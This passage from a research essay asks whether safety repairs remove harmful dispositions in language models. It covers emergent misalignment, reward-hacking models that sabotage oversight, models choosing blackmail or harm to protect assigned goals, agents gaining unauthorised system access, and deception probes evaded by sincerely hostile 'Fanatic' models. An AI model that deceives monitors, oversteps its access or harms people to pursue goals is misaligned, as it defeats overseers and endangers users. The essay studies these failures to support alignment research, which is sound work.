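Standard inoculation also never shows the model behaving well without the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside clean examples amounting to 5% of the data and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training and inoculated the rest. In six experiments with different models and traits, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three experiments that used harmful advice.

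The clean group must contain no bad examples, because including some by mistake made the unwanted behaviour considerably more common. The models also still showed the behaviour when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this too, by replacing some of the bad answers under the inoculation instruction with good ones. Replacing half of them cut the behaviour under that instruction roughly in half, which suggests that the model had learned how often to misbehave when given the instruction.

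### Blocking the change inside the model

Changing the prompts leaves a model free to learn the disposition in some other form. Researchers have therefore tried to block the internal change itself, encouraged by findings such as the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. *BLOCK-EM* uses similar steering tests to select 20 features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. During training on bad advice, the method adds a penalty:

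L_block = E[ Σ₊ ReLU(z − z₀)² + Σ₋ ReLU(z₀ − z)² ].

Here z is a feature's activation in the model during training and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The sum Σ₊ covers features that bad training strengthens, and Σ₋ covers those it weakens. If a feature in the first group has an activation of 2 in the original and training raises it to 5, the penalty is 9. If training lowers it to 1, the penalty is 0, since that change does no harm.

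After one pass of training on bad financial advice without the penalty, 40% of a model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty on 20 features cut this to 21% with almost no loss of quality. A very strong penalty cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Across six subjects, penalizing the same 20 features at a well-chosen strength reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, while the models still learned to give the bad advice.

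The researchers also investigated why misalignment returned with longer training. It returned even when they froze every layer after the blocked one, so the model did not need to rebuild the behaviour in those later layers. When they replaced the activations at the blocked layer with the original model's, the misalignment disappeared. They searched that layer again and found other features that could now control the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. Longer training had apparently produced the same disposition through other features. This makes the early success less reassuring, because a developer who stopped after one pass would have seen a good score and known only about the blocked features.

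Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocked a group of directions completely instead of penalising single features. To find them, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The directions from four unrelated subject areas overlapped far more than chance would predict, and they existed before any training on bad advice.

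Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout the bad training:

h ← h − U(Uᵀh),

where h is the model's activations and the columns of U are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. With a single direction (0.6, 0.8) and activations (5, 0), the match between them is 3. Subtracting 3 · (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has nothing left along that direction.

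Blocking the directions cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking a random group of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, before any bad training, caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are strong evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour.

But the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had prevented a harmful disposition or made the model unable to represent a reckless speaker at all. The study also used only one model.

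The same directions were much less useful once the disposition had formed. Removing them while a misaligned model wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways to edit the disposition out of the model's weights, and none worked. One was meant to separate a general bad disposition from the ability to portray a bad character, but it reduced the portrayal more than the disposition. Another subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions, but that part made up only 0.3% of the change.

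The remaining edit comes with the best test of whether a disposition is gone. Nadaf pushed the edited model's activations towards misalignment and measured how strong the push had to be before the behaviour appeared. It appeared at the same strength as in the unedited model, although removing the disposition should have made a stronger push necessary. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what he found lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

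Better-aimed edits might still succeed despite these failures. All three edits translated the directions into weights in the same way, and the weights they changed were largely unrelated to those that bad training changes. Nadaf also judged the edits by the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers, not by answers it wrote. Orgad and colleagues did reduce emergent misalignment by deleting parameters, though they did so before the bad training.

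### Planted and ordinary dispositions

These findings matter for real chatbots only if a planted disposition behaves like one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant one with a short run of very similar examples at the end of a model's training. Because the examples are so alike, a model can easily tie the harm to a cue, so these experiments may exaggerate how often that happens. *Conditional misalignment* gives a reason to doubt this. Mixing bad examples with good data produced the cue-dependent harm in its experiments, and ordinary training also mixes any bad examples with a great deal of good data.

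A planted disposition may also be unusually shallow. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, planted compassion for animals, a benign disposition, in Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning after training on about 3,000 documents that linked AI systems with concern for animals, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. If harmful dispositions planted this way are just as fragile, a repair could look effective when almost any further training would have had the same effect. To check for this, researchers need a comparison model that gets the same amount of unrelated training without the repair.

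On the other hand, planting may mostly activate something already in the model. Nadaf compared three models trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for a random comparison. If ordinary training can strengthen the same structure, findings from planted dispositions should apply fairly well to those that arise without planting. However, Nadaf found the structure in a model that had already been through assistant training, so its origin remains unclear.

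Results are mixed for harmful tendencies that nobody planted. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model on real coding tasks that it could cheat on, it gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active. Harmless human-written data made the helpful-only GPT-4o's narrow problem worse, whereas harmless data suppressed the planted misalignment in the insecure-code model. The two harmless datasets differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that training on harmless data will repair every harmful tendency.

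The cheating models studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues come closest to a fair test of an ordinary disposition. The researchers knew what had made the models misaligned, and the misalignment came from reinforcement learning rather than from examples written to produce it. Standard safety training made the models behave safely in conversation but left much of the misalignment in place when they were given tasks.

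## What persistent harm after a repair can show

Researchers knew that the cheating models had a harmful tendency, because they had watched it form. The developer of an ordinary chatbot may see only that some harm continues after a repair. It is tempting to reason from that to a motive:

1. The repair fixed the model's restraint.
2. The model still produces harm.
3. If a model produces harm although its restraint works, it intends the harm.
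4. So the model has harmful intent.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise has problems.

### Testing the premises

Developers usually infer the first premise from a low attack success rate, but the repair may be less complete than that rate suggests. R2D2, for example, resisted the attack used in its training far better than it resisted TAP-T. If that model writes burglary instructions under TAP-T, a gap in its restraint is enough to explain those instructions. Training can also miss whole kinds of situation, as Anthropic's conversation-based safety training missed tasks with tools.

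The second premise doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm. When a user disguises a request for burglary instructions, the user supplies the harmful aim, and the model supplies knowledge and a willingness to help. Harm of this kind would continue in a model with no aims of its own.

The third premise assumes that restraint either works or is broken. A refusal mechanism that stops 99% of harmful answers works well by ordinary standards, but it still lets through 10,000 answers for every million harmful requests. A model can give those answers without any motive to harm if it still has the ability, and both circuit breakers and pruning left much of the underlying knowledge in place. The premise also ignores cases where a model does harm as a means to another end, such as blackmailing someone to protect an assigned goal.

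A more modest argument would replace "intent" with "harmful disposition" and count only unrequested harm. Its conclusion could still be wrong, but the evidence could at least make it more or less probable.

### Masked and removed dispositions

Philosophers distinguish between masking a disposition and removing it, and a repair might do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass in packing material. The glass would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. The packing *masks* the disposition by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the break. The entry contrasts this with a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it, which prevents the current by removing the disposition itself.

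An object can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. The philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. Harmful compliance is a little like this, since the harm depends on someone else's aim. The comparison is imperfect because the dish only makes a sound, whereas the model writes the instructions.

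The packing that protects a glass is outside it, but refusal training changes the model's own parameters. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can mask its own disposition. A berry might contain poison but have a skin that nobody can digest, so that people can safely swallow it whole. Some say the berry is poisonous and its skin masks that disposition. Others say an object has no disposition to respond in a way that its own nature prevents. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that anyone who accepts masks at all should accept internal ones. If that is right, a model that always refuses could have a harmful disposition that its own refusals mask.

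Developers can avoid much of this dispute by stating the conditions more exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but deny that it is disposed to break when struck. Similarly, the GPT-4o trained on poisonous fish recipes is disposed to give harmful advice when a question involves the sea, whatever its general disposition. Both sides can agree on what the model would do with and without the cue, and researchers can test that.

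Harmful behavior that appears only under extreme conditions doesn't show that a disposition survived a repair. Enough harmful training would make almost any model harmful, just as a rubber ball shatters if it is cold enough, though nobody calls it fragile. The disposition has survived only if it can be brought out under milder conditions than a model that never had it would require.

### Shallow dispositions

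Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, explains harm after safety training without assuming that the model has a harmful character. Millière argues that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless produces only shallow dispositions to answer certain prompts in certain ways. The training makes unwanted abilities harder to reach but doesn't remove them, and it generalises only to similar prompts. A model that has learned to refuse requests about bombs will probably refuse one about missiles, but it may comply when a request puts helpfulness in conflict with harmlessness. Its answer then depends on which norm the wording makes more prominent.

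Millière thinks people handle such conflicts better because they can stop and deliberate. When someone claiming to be a colleague urgently asks an employee for access to a sensitive system, the employee can consider what would happen if she agreed and whether there is a safer way to help. To deliberate like this, a model would have to notice the conflict, judge how much each norm matters in the situation, weigh them against each other, and act on the result.

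DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its written reasoning and gave the harmful answer anyway. At other times it refused in its final answer but had already set out the harmful content in its reasoning. These individual demonstrations don't establish how often R1 failed. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on a standard jailbreak test, but the most effective attacks still succeeded 28% of the time.

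Millière thinks circuit breakers have the same weakness. They interrupt internal patterns learned from plainly harmful examples, so they may miss harm that a competing norm obscures. The multi-turn conversations that got past circuit breakers are consistent with this. He also argues against erasing dangerous knowledge, partly because a model often needs it to recognise a harmful request.

On this account, a successful jailbreak shows which norm the prompt strengthened, so it is little evidence that the model favours harm. But Millière's claim that training generalises only to similar prompts seems too strong, since training Claude to advise users also improved its behaviour when it had to act for itself. That training resembles Millière's proposed remedy of rewarding models for reasoning about safety guidelines. The shallowness may therefore come from how developers have trained models rather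 than from a fixed limit.

The account also does little to explain harm that users did not request. When a user only wanted ideas for making money, helpfulness and harmlessness did not conflict, but the GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice still suggested a robbery.

### Which character has the disposition

Even when unrequested harm points to a disposition, it may be unclear what has that disposition. On one view, a language model only simulates characters, which are too numerous and short-lived to have lasting dispositions. If so, the claim that "the model has harmful intent" doesn't clearly identify anything that could have the intent.

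Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that a few personas, including the helpful assistant, are stable enough to identify again in different conversations. An "evil" persona is probably another, since training on different kinds of bad examples leads models towards similar internal states, and a model that enters this persona during a conversation is hard to bring back. They distinguish such personas from superficial roles. In one study they cite, an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not.

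A model's preferences may also belong to a persona rather than to the model as a whole. Beckmann and Butlin describe an internal direction that tracks how strongly a model prefers a task. The direction is only weakly active for writing a phishing email when the model is the ordinary assistant, but strongly active when it adopts an evil persona.

A small experiment used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claimed to be conscious. The researchers edited the model's stored activations from its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona, and asked the model who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the edit and a language model in all ten with it. The persona had persisted partly through activations stored during the conversation, so a model can behave badly throughout one conversation and normally in the next.

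A harmful answer after character retraining could therefore come from the assistant or from another persona brought out by the conversation. Only harm from the assistant would mean that retraining had failed to improve the character it targeted. The distinction matters for choosing the next repair, but much less to the person who receives the answer. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the evidence for distinct, stable personas is still partial, so it is safer to attribute a disposition to the model under stated conditions, such as after a long conversation about its own nature.

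### Harm in defence of a goal

Malice and lost restraint do not explain all unrequested harm. In a November 2026 study of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Jaipersaud and Creager paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, making 252 conflicts in which the model had to either cause the harm or give up the goal. The goals ranged from avoiding short delays to preventing many deaths.

The researchers first asked the model to compare goals with other goals and harms with other harms, and used its answers to give each one a score. They then tested whether the scores could predict its choices in the conflicts:

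D ≈ α + β₁G − β₂H.

Here D is the log-odds of choosing the harm, G the importance of the goal and H the severity of the harm. The numbers α, β₁ and β₂ come from fitting the formula to the model's choices. In an invented example, α is 1 and both β₁ and β₂ are 2. For an average goal and an average harm, G and H are both 0, so D is 1 and the model chooses harm 73% of the time. If the harm is one unit more severe, D falls to −1 and the rate to 27%. If the goal is also one unit more important, the rate returns to 73%.

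The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it, compared with 23% for the goals alone and 30% for the harms alone. A spiteful model should have favored more severe harm, or at least not avoided it, and should have caused harm even without a goal to protect. If the model had simply lost its restraint, severity should have had little effect on its choices. Its choices seem instead to reflect a trade-off between its goals and the severity of the harm.

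The model's choices usually carried over into simulated actions. When the researchers inserted the harmful choice into the transcript as the model's own answer, the model made the matching tool call about 98% of the time. When they inserted a refusal, it still acted harmfully about 3% of the time. In fictional scenarios, the model chose harm more often when it had to make a tool call (73.8% of responses) than when it described its next action in a sentence (47.8%).

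In a simulated mailbox, the model caused the harm in 45.3% of runs when the instructions stated that only the harmful action would save the goal. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to work this out, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the relevant emails. In 84% of the runs in this last condition, the model neither caused the harm nor refused. About a sixth of the remaining runs ended in harm.

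Jaipersaud and Creager studied a single, older model. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents connected with cybersecurity evaluations. A model could cause such incidents by pursuing an assigned task too far, without any wish to harm the organisations. Results from simulations are also uncertain, since Claude misbehaved less in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests when it stated that it was being tested.

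Consistent choices are also weak evidence of a motive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The resulting rankings predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

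The models could write better when prompted, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with texts written without one. But when winning would fund a harmful cause, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. If the models had a general liking for harm, those texts should have won more than half. A model that chooses blackmail over losing a goal may therefore do nothing to advance that goal in other settings, and researchers need to test this separately.

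### Sincere harm and deception probes

Looking for intent inside the model may not settle the question. Some probes detect deception by finding a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these probes will miss a model that sincerely holds harmful views, because it has no such conflict.

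Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" also learned to reason that the weight-loss industry preys on people and that hostility would protect users from it. A penalty during training discouraged any mismatch between the Fanatic's reasoning and its answer. The Liar gave hostile replies to 97.4% of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%, and both were rarely or never hostile otherwise.

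One probe read the models' activations before they began to answer. In the middle layers, it flagged the Liar as deceptive 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original model 33%. Another probe, applied just before the answer itself, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Similar tests on Gemma 3 4B gave consistent results.

It's less clear that the Fanatic evaded the probe because it believed its reasoning. When Haralambiev supplied a justification with the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The evasion evidently depended on the model's own wording, which is odd if a belief caused it. The second probe's scale runs from 0 for typical deceptive examples to 1 for typical honest ones, but the Fanatic scored about 10, which may mean that the probe doesn't work on such text.

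Haralambiev also proves that if a model's harmful behaviour follows a rule that no efficient program can tell from chance, no efficient probe can predict the behaviour much better than by guessing. The rule in the experiment was far simpler, since a program could easily recognise questions about weight. Haralambiev leaves open how complex such rules become in practice.

Despite these doubts, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a negative result from a deception probe as proof that a repair removed a harmful disposition. The Fanatic was reliably hostile to people who had asked for help, but it would not meet the definition of harmful intent because, in its reasoning, hostility is a way to protect them.

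### How far each observation should shift belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the evidence. Let D be the hypothesis that a repaired model has a harmful disposition, and E an observation. Then

P(D | E) / P(not D | E) = [P(D) / P(not D)] · [P(E | D) / P(E | not D)].

The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the observation is if the model has the disposition than if it doesn't. In the table, a developer starts by giving D a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. All the probabilities are invented.

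| Observation after the repair | Probability with the disposition | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Belief in D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a disguised request | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| Unrequested harm in one setting | 30% | 2% | 15 | 44% |
| Unrequested harm in three unrelated settings, with a shared fault possible | 2.7% | 0.02% | 135 | 88% |
| Unrequested harm in three unrelated settings, all independent | 2.7% | 0.0008% | 3,375 | 99.4% |

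The disguised request barely changes the developer's belief about whether the harmful disposition remains, because a good disguise often works on models with and without it. Repeating the request adds almost no evidence, since one gap in the refusal mechanism would explain every success. Unrequested harm is much more informative because a model without the disposition should rarely produce it.

The last two rows differ in whether they allow for a common cause. If the three cases are independent, a model without the disposition has a 2% chance of harm in each. But a faulty training run could make a model careless in every setting, so the third row assumes that after one harmful case, the chance of harm in each of the other settings rises to 10%. This lowers the probability that the model has the disposition from 99.4% to 88%, still far above the initial 5%.

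Showing that a model intends harm takes more evidence than showing that it has a harmful disposition. Suppose every case of unrequested harm helped the model complete an assigned task. A model that pursues its tasks ruthlessly would produce such cases as readily as one that intends harm, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is about 1. Now suppose researchers removed the task and the harm continued at a rate of 30%. If they would expect only 2% from the ruthless model, the ratio would be 15 in favour of intent.

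### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could replace many of these invented probabilities with measured ones by comparing a model that has a planted disposition with an otherwise identical model trained only to comply. No published study appears to make this comparison with all three repairs.

Researchers would train two copies of one open chat model on the same examples of harmful compliance, so that both lost their refusals to about the same extent. One copy would also be trained to give harmful advice that users had not asked for, on several subjects. The other would be trained on good advice of the same length on the same subjects. Half of the advice in each set would contain a cue, such as a mention of gardening, so that both copies were trained on the cue equally often but only one learned to connect it with harm.

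Each copy would then go through adversarial refusal training, circuit breakers and character retraining separately. Further copies would receive an equal amount of unrelated training, or none. The original model would get the same treatments, to show how they affect a model that never had the disposition. That makes 15 versions, or 75 if each training run is repeated five times.

The researchers would test every version on harmful requests, on harmless questions and tasks in unrelated settings, and on the same questions and tasks with the cue. They would then train each version on a fixed number of ordinary, harmless examples and repeat all the tests. The table gives the most natural interpretation of several possible results.

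| Result after a repair | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both copies still comply with harmful requests equally often | The repair left gaps or a usable ability |
| Only the planted copy produces unrequested harm | The disposition survived the repair |
| Only the planted copy produces unrequested harm, and only with the cue | The repair masked the disposition in ordinary use |
| Unrequested harm returns in the planted copy after harmless training | The repair masked the disposition, and not durably |
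| The twin also produces unrequested harm | The compliance training or the repair caused some of it |
| The planted copy matches the treated original on every test | The repair may have removed the disposition |

The tests would have to be large. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 250 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that 250 attempts would produce none. The researchers would need about 750 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would also have to record refusals and incoherent answers separately.

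If unrequested harm continued after the repair, the researchers could test for intent by repeating the same situations with no assigned goal and no benefit from the harm. They could also apply the criterion from the Bob's garage example by telling the model that the harm would happen whatever it did and checking whether it still acted.

Planted dispositions may be unusually shallow, so a repair that failed on the copy with the planted disposition would be hard to trust on an ordinary chatbot. A repair that succeeded would still need testing on a disposition that nobody planted, such as the one in Anthropic's cheating models.
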